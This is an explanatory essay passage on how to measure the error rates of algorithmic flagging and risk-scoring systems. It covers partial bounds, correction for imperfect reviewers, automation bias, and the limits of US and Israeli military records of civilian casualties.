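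Guerdan and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the records from the American care programme that had used costs as its label for medical need. They compared enrolling patients by the software's score alone with letting doctors decide after seeing the score, and measured the share of patients left out who truly did not need the programme. Assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts could have influenced the doctors, they found that the score alone did worse in every group except white patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges would have shown this only for patients aged 65 and over. They caution that the synthetic data cannot support firm conclusions about the real programme.

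A randomised trial can give the exact difference in error rates between people working with and without the software, apart from sampling error. Suppose judges decide 1,000 randomly chosen cases with a recommendation from the software and another 1,000 without one. In the cases without a recommendation, they release 750 defendants without bail, of whom 600 come to court and 150 do not. In the cases with one, they release 740, of whom 610 come and 130 do not.

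The recommendation has prevented 20 wrongful releases. Both groups should also contain about the same number of defendants who would come to court if released without bail. The judges released ten more of these defendants when they saw the recommendation, so they must have set bail needlessly for ten fewer. That makes about 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases in total, although nobody knows how many of the defendants given bail would have come to court without it. The calculation works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, so judges should not tell defendants about it.

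Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data from such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 first arrests. Seeing a risk score's recommendation made no significant difference to the judges' error rate. The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only bounds on how its errors would compare with the judges'. The bounds still showed that following the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed, and to more errors overall when the outcome was new violent crime. By contrast, the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that the algorithm did better than most judges who overrode it.

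### Whether wide ranges are any use

The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 but later judged the results too wide to be useful, according to Manski. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect because they often include zero, so they can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

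A wide range can still rule out a widely quoted figure, although the complaint is fair when the range runs from 0.9% to 100%, as the agency's first range for recall did. In April 2020, 12.5% of Italians with a confirmed infection had died. Manski and Molinari showed that the death rate among everyone infected was at most 8.6%, even though their range for the infection rate ran from 0.3% to 51%. To calculate that limit, they needed only the lower end of the infection range, which already included some infections that the tests had missed.

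The agency can make some decisions from the widest range alone. Suppose a minister wants to stop payments automatically whenever the software flags a claim, and promises that no more than a quarter of the people affected will be honest. Precision cannot exceed 58%, so at least 42% of the 5,000 people, or 2,100, would be honest. The minister would therefore break the promise however many of the skipped flags are correct.

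The range is too wide to tell whether the agency should investigate the 2,000 skipped flags. Suppose an investigation costs £500, including the burden on the claimant, and each fraud found saves £2,000. Investigating all of them is then worthwhile if more than 25% are fraud. Under the monotonicity assumption the rate is between 0% and 30%, so the agency could lose up to £1 million or gain up to £200,000.

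Manski describes two rules for such choices. Maximin picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, which here means leaving the skipped flags alone. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most the agency could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight. That maximum is £1 million for investigating every skipped flag and £200,000 for investigating none, so this rule also leads to leaving them alone if the agency has to treat them all the same way.

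If the agency can investigate some flags and skip others, the minimax-regret choice is to investigate a share of 200,000 / (200,000 + 1,000,000), or one sixth, which is about 333 flags. Manski presents such rules as ways to reach a reasonable decision, not a provably optimal one. If the agency chose the 333 at random, it could also estimate the fraud rate among skipped flags. It would expect to find about 17 frauds, which would put that rate between roughly 3% and 8%, far too low to justify investigating the rest.

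## Correcting for reviewers who are sometimes wrong

Even a random sample gives a misleading error rate if the reviewers make mistakes. Sensitivity and specificity describe a reviewer's errors, just as they describe a medical test's. Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the reviewer calls fraudulent, and specificity is the share of honest claims that the reviewer clears.

Suppose the invented agency's reviewers have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among the 5,000 flags, they would confirm 900 of the 1,000 frauds but also accuse 400 of the 4,000 honest claimants, so precision would appear to be 26% instead of 20%. Among the 95,000 unflagged claims, they would find 900 of the 1,000 frauds and accuse 9,400 of the 94,000 honest claimants. The fraud rate there would appear to be 10.8%, about ten times the true 1.05%, because almost everyone in that group is honest and could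 be wrongly accused. Recall would appear to be 11% instead of 50%.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives their standard correction from the two ways a positive result can arise:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

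Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20% for the agency's flags and (0.1084 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 1.05% for the unflagged claims. The formula cannot be used if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the reviewer is then as likely to accuse an honest claimant as a fraudulent one, and the verdicts contain no information.

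The correction removes the bias but increases the sampling error, because that error is also divided by 0.80. With 400 checked flags, the margin of error is 5.4 points either way, compared with 3.9 for perfect reviewers. With 1,000 checked unflagged claims, it is 2.4 points, so the interval runs from below zero to about 3.5%, or 3,300 missed frauds. In about one sample in five, the estimate itself would be negative. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero, which is sensible, but such a zero is not evidence that the software missed nothing.

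Those margins hold only if the agency knows its reviewers' accuracy exactly. If it believed their specificity was 91% when it was 90%, it would estimate 2,160 missed frauds, more than twice the true number. If it believed the figure was 89%, it would estimate none. To measure a specificity of 90% to within one point, the agency would need to test its reviewers on about 3,500 claims already known to be honest.

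It would take less work to send each accusation against an unflagged claimant to a second reviewer, who gathers fresh evidence. A case would count as fraud only if both reviewers found fraud. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair would wrongly accuse 1% of honest claimants and find 81% of the frauds. The apparent fraud rate would fall to 1.8%, and the margin of error after correction would fall to about one percentage point. This would require roughly 108 extra reviews.

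The accuracy figures also have to come from the same kind of claim as the ones being corrected. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the correction needs unbiased estimates of accuracy that are valid for the application at hand. Honest claims that the software flags probably look more suspicious than other honest claims, so reviewers may find them harder to clear. If reviewers' specificity were 80% on flagged claims, they would confirm 34% of those claims, and a correction that assumed 90% specificity would estimate precision at 30%. The agency should measure its reviewers' accuracy separately for flagged and unflagged claims.

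### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Sometimes nobody has enough cases with known answers. Latent-class models then estimate the reviewers' accuracy and the true rate together, from the pattern of agreement between reviewers. Hui and Walter's version needs two tests and two populations. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies*, a veterinary study, lists its assumptions:

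- The true rate differs between the populations.
- Each test is equally accurate in both populations.
- The tests' errors are independent. If someone already knew the truth about a case, learning one test's result would not help them predict the other's.

The agency could treat two reviewers as the tests, and flagged and unflagged claims as the populations. If both reviewers are right 90% of the time, their verdicts will look like this:

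| Verdicts | Flagged claims | Unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both say fraud | 17% | 1.8% |
| Only the first says fraud | 9% | 9% |
| Only the second says fraud | 9% | 9% |
| Both say honest | 65% | 80.2% |

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation behind the first row, where p is the true rate, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity:

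P(both positive) = Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

For the flags, this is 0.81 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 17%. Each column adds up to 100%, so only three of its numbers are independent. The two columns together give six, enough to solve for two sensitivities, two specificities and two fraud rates. The evaluator also has to assume that reviewers do better than guessing, because the equations work equally well with "fraud" and "honest" swapped.

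Dawid and Skene's 1979 model can handle many reviewers, even if each sees only some of the cases. They developed it to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Each reviewer has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each verdict for each true answer. The computer starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each reviewer's matrix. It then re-estimates the truth, giving more weight to the more accurate reviewers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

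For example, suppose one reviewer who is right 90% of the time calls a flagged case fraudulent, and two who are right 60% of the time call it honest. A majority vote would clear the claimant. Starting from the 20% fraud rate among flagged cases, the model estimates a 50% chance of fraud.

### Reviewers who share a file

Both models assume that reviewers make errors independently, which is rarely true of reviewers who read the same file. Suppose two reviewers use an intelligence file that is wrong about 8% of claimants, and each misreads it 2% of the time. Each reviewer is right about 90% of the time, but the models would estimate 98%, because they would measure how often the verdicts match the file rather than the truth about the claimant. They would estimate a fraud rate of 24.8% among flagged claims and 8.9% among unflagged claims, and therefore a recall of 13%. Adding more reviewers who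 read the same file would not help.

High agreement can therefore be a bad sign. The table compares two pairs of reviewers who each check the same 400 flags.

| | Separate evidence | Same file |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 90% | 90% |
| Flags on which they agree | 328 (82%) | 384 (96%) |
| Agreed verdicts that are wrong | 4 | 31 |

Two reviewers who cleared every unflagged claim without opening it would also agree every time.

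Language models used as reviewers have the same weakness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used the Dawid-Skene method to estimate a ceiling on how often two models agree on a false claim. For some pairs, the measured rate was above the ceiling, because the method can treat agreement on a falsehood as evidence that the claim is true.

Statisticians can model dependence between reviewers, but they need to know which reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, researchers added a dependence term for two blood tests because both measured the same biological process. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing the choice on how the tests work, and warns that ignoring dependence can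 bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. For human reviewers, that means finding out which databases, informants and colleagues they relied on. Even reviewers with separate files can make the same mistake if a fraud is hard for anyone to detect.

### What happens when reviewers see the AI's answer

The software itself can be the shared source of error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Medical researchers describe a related flaw, incorporation bias, in which a test's result forms part of the standard used to judge that test. A reviewer who confirms a flag partly because the software raised it introduces both biases.

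Suppose seeing a flag raises reviewers' sensitivity to 95% but lowers their specificity to 70%. They would then confirm 43% of the agency's flags. If the evaluator corrected that share using the 90% figures measured in a blind test, the estimate would be 41%, about twice the true precision.

Experiments show that wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy, although the size of the effect varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated,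 so these figures don't predict error rates in a real clinic.

Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These samples are small, but they suggest that evaluators should hide the software's reasons from reviewers, as well as its score.

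The experiment most similar to targeting found a smaller effect. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 young civilians from nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed most of them advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, but the denominators include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets had nothing at stake except a few bonus points for taking part, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, so the gap between the groups may not be entirely due to military training.

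Some errors are much harder for reviewers to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, but people who were sceptical of AI did better. An agency that tests its reviewers only on obvious mistakes will overestimate their accuracy.

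AI reviewers are also swayed by earlier answers. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 business messages that an older model had misclassified. It gave the same wrong label 82% of the time when it could see the older model's answer, and 66% of the time when it could not. Hiding the answer helped, but GPT-4.1 still made most of the same errors on these messages.

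There can still be good reasons to show officials a score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County, in which showing supervisors a risk score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. But because the score influenced the placements, an evaluator could not use them as independent evidence that the score was right.

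### Keeping verdicts independent

In a blind review, the reviewer doesn't see the flag, the score, or any notes by people who knew about them. Chanda's and Kahn's teams both recorded a first answer before showing the AI's, and an agency can do the same. The evaluator uses the first verdict to measure the software's accuracy, and compares it with the final verdict to measure how much the software sways reviewers. Officials can act on the final verdict. Sometimes blind verdicts arise by accident. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied an American county whose computer system could display a child-protection risk score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones.

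If a file exists only because the software flagged the case, a reviewer can infer the flag even after the score is removed. For example, an army may start watching someone after its software flags them, so a reviewer who sees a thick surveillance file can guess that the person was flagged. The evaluator can limit the file to material collected before the flag, or have staff compile equally thick files on some unflagged cases if that doesn't require intrusive new surveillance.

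Two reviewers should work separately and, where possible, use different sources. A third reviewer, the adjudicator, can settle their disagreements with more time and evidence. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements will miss the 31 shared errors in the example above, so the adjudicator should also re-examine a random sample of the cases on which the reviewers agreed, without being told which cases those are.

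Seeded cases can show how accurate each reviewer is and whether reviewers' errors are independent. If two reviewers are each wrong on 10% of seeds and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 1% of them. If both are wrong on the same 8%, their errors are related. For a targeting system, the seeds should include files with realistic faults, such as phones that have been passed on to someone else, which reportedly caused most of Lavender's errors.

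### Expert judgement after cardiac arrest

Some outcomes are impossible to observe, so an expert's opinion is the best evidence available. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody can learn whether that patient would have woken up. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Counting all of them as possible recoveries would have raised the recovery rate from 26% to 86%, a range too wide to be useful.

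Thirty-eight specialists spent more than 1,000 hours reviewing the cases in groups of three or four. They saw the scans and a structured summary, could ask questions, and then each independently estimated the patient's chance of recovery on a seven-step scale. They made 4,381 estimates. In 36% of the cases, every reviewer in the group put the chance below 1%. If an evaluator trusted only those unanimous judgments, the upper limit on the recovery rate would fall from 86% to about 64%.

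The researchers also tested the experts by showing them 34 cases again at least a year later without telling them, and the typical expert gave the same answer. They also included, without telling the experts, 30 patients who had recovered, and no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or less for any of them. Because all 30 had recovered, this test measured how well the experts recognized patients who could recover, but not how often they thought a patient could recover when that patient could not. The experts also knew that the other patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. In 48% of the cases, they disagreed about whether the chance of recovery was below 1%.

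Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used these expert estimates to evaluate prediction models. They treated the experts' average as a record of belief, not as the truth, and scored it separately from the known outcomes. They did not use a Dawid-Skene model to infer a single true answer from the experts' conflicting estimates, because experts may disagree when the patient's outcome was itself uncertain.

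Keeping the scores separate revealed a conflict that a single score would have hidden. Two models ranked the 1,068 patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the 1,429 other patients, one model's predictions differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the other's by only five. But the model closer to the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes, with a mean squared error of 0.407 compared with 0.116. An evaluator of a targeting system could likewise report separately how often the system's flags matched established facts and how often they matched analysts' opinions.

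### Reviewers who work for the deployer

In the cardiac-arrest study, experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave slightly lower estimates of recovery than outsiders did. Lower estimates make the decision to withdraw treatment look better, so the gap may reflect bias. Elmer and colleagues point out that the outsiders may instead have been less certain because they did not know the hospital. Since bias remains possible, an evaluator should compare the two groups.

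A deployer's own staff may have reasons to confirm its flags, particularly if overturning one would embarrass a colleague or lead to a compensation claim against the institution. They also tend to use its databases and its definition of an error. If the agency's reviewers leaned toward confirming flags and their specificity fell to 75%, they would confirm 38% of flags. Averaging ten such reviewers' verdicts would give the same 38% with a smaller margin of error.

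The agency could give outside reviewers a random subset of the same cases, with the same evidence but without the first verdicts. If the outsiders clear many more claimants, the evaluator should look for the reason in individual files before deciding which group is right. Both groups also need to apply the same standard of proof, because a stricter standard raises specificity but lowers sensitivity. For example, the US military requires a report of civilian casualties to be more likely than not true, which is stricter than accepting any plausible report.

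Staff verdicts are still useful if the evaluator can justify an assumption about which kind of error staff make more often. If they wrongly confirm more flags than they wrongly reject, the share of flags that are wrong is at least the share they reject. For example, the agency's original reviewers, who are right 90% of the time, reject 74% of flags when 80% are actually wrong.

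## Reading military records of civilian casualties

When an army investigates deaths from its own strikes, its staff are reviewing their employer's work, and their files are often the only official evidence of what went wrong. The files cover only deaths that someone reported, that staff could trace to a strike and that a commander accepted. They also don't directly measure how often a system flags the wrong target, because a strike on the right building can kill the family next door and a strike on the wrong building kills nobody if it is empty.

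### How an American allegation becomes a record

The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, explains its procedure in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), and cases can drop out at every step.

1. Report. A civilian harm assessment cell, a small team at a regional command, collects reports from troops, journalists, charities, residents and social media. It needs a date, a time, a specific location, and some sign that people were hurt and that US forces were responsible. Staff should ask the source for missing details where they can, but some reports never contain enough to assess. Deaths that nobody reports don't enter the process at all.
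2. Initial review. Staff look for US operations near that place and time. If they find none, they can recommend closing the case. A gap in the strike log can therefore end a case, and so can a witness who remembers the wrong day.
3. Assessment. A unit that wasn't directly involved in the strike weighs the evidence and decides whether US forces more likely than not harmed civilians. If so, the allegation is what the military has usually called a credible report. The commander approves the assessment, sends it back or gives it to another unit.
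4. Formal investigation. A commander may order one if the case is complex or serious, or if someone may have broken the rules. This step is optional, so a credible report may never lead to an investigation.
5. Publication. Once a year the department tells Congress which cases it has upheld. It leaves out harm from weapons that allies operated, and people who lost their protection as civilians by taking part in the fighting.

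Staff can reopen a case when new information arrives. In 2025, US Africa Command re-examined video of an April 2018 strike near El Burr, Somalia, after civil society groups sent it information. It had already acknowledged killing a woman and a child, and it then added a teenage boy, changing the official count for 2018 seven years later.

Modest losses at each step add up. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and kills civilians in 100 of them.

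| Step | Strikes that killed civilians still in the process |
|---|---|
| Civilians died | 100 |
| Someone reported the deaths | 60 |
| The report had enough detail | 48 |
| Staff matched it to a strike | 36 |
| Reviewers upheld it | 18 |
| The finding appeared in that year's report | 12 |

The published rate is 1.2%, while the true rate is 10%:

published rate = true rate × share reported × share with enough detail × share matched × share upheld × share published

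1.2% = 10% × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.67

If the army also opened three formal investigations, its investigation rate would be 0.3%. A reader who knew all five shares could work backwards to the true rate, but armies rarely publish any of them. The formula leaves out false allegations that reviewers uphold, which would raise the published rate.

### What the standard of proof does to thin evidence

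As the department explains it, "more likely than not" is a fairly low bar for reports of deaths. A report meets the standard if there is reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians and no stronger reason to believe they did not. On that reading, one plausible witness should be enough if no other evidence contradicts them.

The reviewer still has to decide what counts as a contradiction. Aerial video that shows nobody near a house can look like evidence against a report, but the video would not show a family indoors. According to The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians*, the US-led coalition relied mostly on video and its own strike records to count civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State (ISIS).

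A yes-or-no standard can also distort the total even if reviewers apply it perfectly. Suppose they have 200 thinly documented reports, each with a 30% chance of being true, and 50 well-documented ones, each with an 80% chance. They reject the 200 and uphold the 50. About 60 of the rejected reports and 40 of the upheld ones are true, so the army publishes 50 cases when the real number is about 100. It could avoid this by recording a probability for each report and adding up the probabilities: 200 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.80 = 100.

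### What researchers found when they checked the records

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested the official count in Iraq by starting from strikes instead of allegations. They visited nearly 150 bombing sites in the north of the country between April 2016 and June 2017, according to Common Dreams (2017). Their sample was all 103 airstrikes they could identify in three areas under ISIS control. They gave the coalition's analysts the coordinates and date ranges and examined the answers, according to a passage of theirs quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Those who don’t count and those who can’t count*.

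Civilians died in one in five of the strikes, about 31 times the rate in the coalition's own data. Those data showed civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017).

The 103 strikes were not a random sample of all those in Iraq, since they came from only three areas, while the official figure covered the whole country. Even a random sample of that size would leave the rate uncertain, between about 13% and 28%. If the three areas were more crowded than most places the coalition bombed, part of the gap reflects location and not missed deaths. Location is unlikely to explain a factor of 31, or even the factor of 20 at the low end of the interval. If the three areas were typical, the coalition had recorded only about 3% of the strikes that killed civilians. The coalition had not responded publicly three weeks after publication,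 according to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

The New York Times later obtained more than 1,300 of the military's own reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria from September 2014 to January 2018, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. The reports showed that flawed intelligence and rushed targeting contributed to many deaths, and the newspaper found hundreds more deaths that the reports did not mention. Such files can help an evaluator learn why strikes go wrong, such as how often staff mistook a home for a military site. But they cannot be used to count all the wrong strikes, and the causes they show may be unrepresentative if some kinds of mistake are easier to detect than others.

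Formal investigations are the most thorough part of the system, but they have often had little evidence from the ground. *In Search of Answers*, a study by researchers from the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School, covers 228 US investigations of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in only 16% of them, or about 36 cases, as The Intercept (2020) reported. Investigators interviewed American military witnesses but almost never spoke to survivors or relatives, according to The Nation (2024).

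These shares cover only cases that the military chose to investigate formally. Site visits were probably even rarer in cases that ended with an assessment. The study describes how investigators worked and doesn't measure how often they were wrong, but it gives a reason to doubt a finding of no civilian deaths if nobody visited the site.

The military did not always investigate strikes that it had itself estimated to have killed many people. Ramming Chappell (2024) recounts a strike on Baghuz, Syria, in which US aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd and then two 2,000-pound bombs on survivors. The military first estimated that about 70 people had died, most of them women and children, and later raised the estimate to 80. An Air Force lawyer reported a possible war crime, but nobody investigated, and coalition forces bulldozed the site. The Pentagon later reviewed the strike, but it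 classified the review and published a two-page summary, according to Inkstick's *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation*. A count of only acknowledged cases would have missed this strike, one of the deadliest of the campaign.

### The American system since 2025

After press reports about such strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm and keep better records of it. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported in May that the department had fully met none of the objectives. By February 2025 it had mostly completed six or seven of them (the report gives both figures), but then many offices stopped work because officials had proposed cutting or abolishing the programme. By April 2026 the defence secretary had not announced a decision on those proposals.

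The Army was building a shared database for reports and investigations of civilian harm, due to open in October 2025, but stopped funding it. Before the funding stopped, users who tested the database had found it unusable. Without it, each command keeps its own records, which makes it harder to compare them or tell whether two files describe the same strike.

The watchdog also found that military guidance lacked minimum standards for assessments, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to consult. Two commands could therefore examine the same allegation differently and reach different verdicts. The watchdog checked whether the department had carried out its plan but did not check whether the department's verdicts were correct, so its findings cannot show how many deaths the records miss.

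The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the office at the centre of the plan, had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The command had only recently begun to fill one of the gaps in the older investigations by interviewing people whom US operations had harmed. In November 2024 it told a workshop about its first such interview under the new programme.

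Pentagon officials reject the charge that they are breaking the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspector general that the center still had full-time staff and that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires. He saw no need for a new plan to ensure compliance, but said reviews of the center and the wider policy were under way. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal obligations. According to Army Times, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested to Congress that some of the disruption came from reorganisation, not from an attempt to scrap the programme.

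The inspector general replied that the law requires the senior official to oversee compliance and the center to perform specific tasks, so having an official and some staff was not enough. Colby expected the review of the center by the end of January 2026. In July it was still overdue, according to a letter from lawmakers (Office of Rep. Jason Crow, 2026).

### What the 2025 report counts

The department's casualty report for 2025 acknowledges 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024 (Singh and Ali, 2026, *US military operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, official says, citing Pentagon*). All the casualties acknowledged for 2025 came from three airstrikes in Yemen, where the United States fought the Houthi movement that spring. The rise doesn't show whether US forces picked wrong targets more often, because the report doesn't give the number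 of strikes for either year.

The report gives two different death tolls for one of the three strikes, near Saada on 28 April. A table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured, but the text reverses those numbers. The total of 153 deaths uses the table's figure and would be 132 if 47 people had died near Saada. The text is probably wrong, because an official who spoke to The Intercept for *Total Whitewash* (2026) also said that one attack had killed 68.

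The unit involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses for any of the three strikes, because the area was contested. It used intelligence, images and public sources. This approach is understandable in Houthi territory, though the unit might still have been able to interview witnesses by telephone or through local organisations.

| Region | Reports upheld | Reports rejected | Reports still open |
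|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 3 | Not given | 15 |
| Africa | 1, for the 2018 strike in Somalia | 2 | 3 |
| Iraq and Syria | 1, for a 2018 operation | Not given | Not given |
| Latin America and nearby waters | 0 | Not given | Not given |

The figures for Africa are complete enough to calculate limits on the share of reports that will end as credible. The command has upheld one of six reports and three are still open, so the final share will be between 17% and 67%. A reader cannot calculate the same limits for Yemen without knowing how many reports Central Command rejected. By almost nine months after the campaign ended, it had completed its assessments of the three reports it upheld. At that pace, the other 15 would take nearly four more years.

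The department's figure of zero civilian casualties in Latin America depends on whom it counts as a civilian. US forces killed more than 120 people in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific in 2025, according to *Total Whitewash*. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", while critics call the strikes extrajudicial killings. The report refers readers to the legal definitions of civilians and combatants, but gives no evidence about who was on the boats.

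Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, adds that the department newly acknowledged nine deaths from earlier years. Outside counts for Yemen are higher. For example, Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, reports 208 deaths for the same campaign.

### An AI assistant that saves time

While losing staff, the center developed an AI assistant to help military staff analyse information about civilians in a war zone. It also worked with a company to test a version connected to Maven, the targeting system. In an Army exercise, civil affairs staff who used that version cut the time they needed for "validating civilian environment information" by 97%, which would reduce a two-hour task to under four minutes.

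The Intercept described this as a faster way to produce civilian assessments, which a reader could easily take to mean assessments of whether a strike killed civilians. But the center's wording refers to checking information about the civilians and civilian sites in an area. Such checks could help prevent a strike on a school, but they do not establish who died in such a strike.

The 97% also measures only speed. The center's report doesn't include how often the assistant was right, or whether staff missed more errors when they worked faster. An evaluator could give staff 400 sites whose current use is known, including some former military buildings that are now schools or clinics. The evaluator would give only half the staff the assistant, then compare how many civilian sites each group missed. If the group with the assistant missed 12% and the other group 5%, it would be hard to justify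 using the assistant to save time. Requests from several Army corps for improved versions suggest that the tool is useful, but they aren't evidence that it is accurate.

### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

Israel's procedure focuses on criminal law. The military examines an allegation and may order a criminal investigation at once or send the case to the General Staff's fact-finding assessment mechanism. The mechanism's officers, who come from outside the chain of command involved, collect evidence for the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer. The Advocate General then decides whether there is enough suspicion of a crime to investigate further.

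An officer who reasonably relied on a wrong flag has probably committed no crime, so the case can close without a finding of fault even though the army hit the wrong person. An evaluator who counted only cases with a finding of fault would miss such errors.

In 2025 Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, found 52 cases in English-language news between October 2023 and June 2025 in which Israel's military had said it was investigating, or would investigate, alleged harm or wrongdoing by its forces in Gaza or the West Bank. Seven had closed with no finding of fault, 39 had no reported outcome, and six had ended with some finding of fault. One of those six led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees rather than for a strike. The military replied that it examines allegations of misconduct whatever their source, in line with Israeli and international law.

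The charity's main figure, that 88% of cases had closed without fault or remained unresolved, is correct, but most of those cases were unresolved. Only 13% of all cases had ended in a finding of no fault. Depending on how the 39 unresolved cases end, the share with a finding of fault could be anywhere from 12% to 87%. Even a final figure would not apply to all Israeli strikes, because the charity counted only cases that attracted both press attention and a promise to investigate.

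### One investigation from 13,629 munitions

In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the war with Iran, told senators there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions", The Intercept reported. The investigation concerned the February strike on a school in Minab. That is an investigation rate of about 0.007% per munition, from which a reader might conclude that US weapons almost never hit civilians by mistake.

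But the figure measures how often the command opened an investigation. The same deaths would have produced a rate ten times as high if the command had opened ten investigations, and a rate of zero if it had dismissed its last civilian harm specialist and opened none. The one case is also not a confirmed error, because the investigation is still open.

Cooper told the senators that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* (2026). Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend checking, and that only the reported strike in Minab matched a US strike and US munitions. Israel was also bombing Iran, so some of the other strikes may well have been Israeli. But a report can also fail to match because the log is incomplete or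 staff searched too narrowly, and they had little time in one weekend to rule that out. In July the command told The Intercept that it had no new information about its investigations.

Four checks help a reader of this or any similar record:

- Denominator: find out whether the army divides by munitions, strikes, targets or allegations. Several munitions may hit one target, so a rate per munition looks smaller. If the 13,629 munitions had hit 5,000 targets, the same single investigation would be one in 5,000. For an evaluation of AI, the useful denominator is the number of strikes on targets that the software suggested, which none of these records gives.
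- Detection: ask how the army would have learned of a death, and whether anyone examined strikes that drew no complaint. A thorough check of 100 strikes chosen at random would reveal more about the error rate than 100 allegations. In a large war, it may also be the only check that a small team can finish. A study that the center commissioned found that commanders in such a war may need to assess harm across a whole campaign instead of incident by incident.
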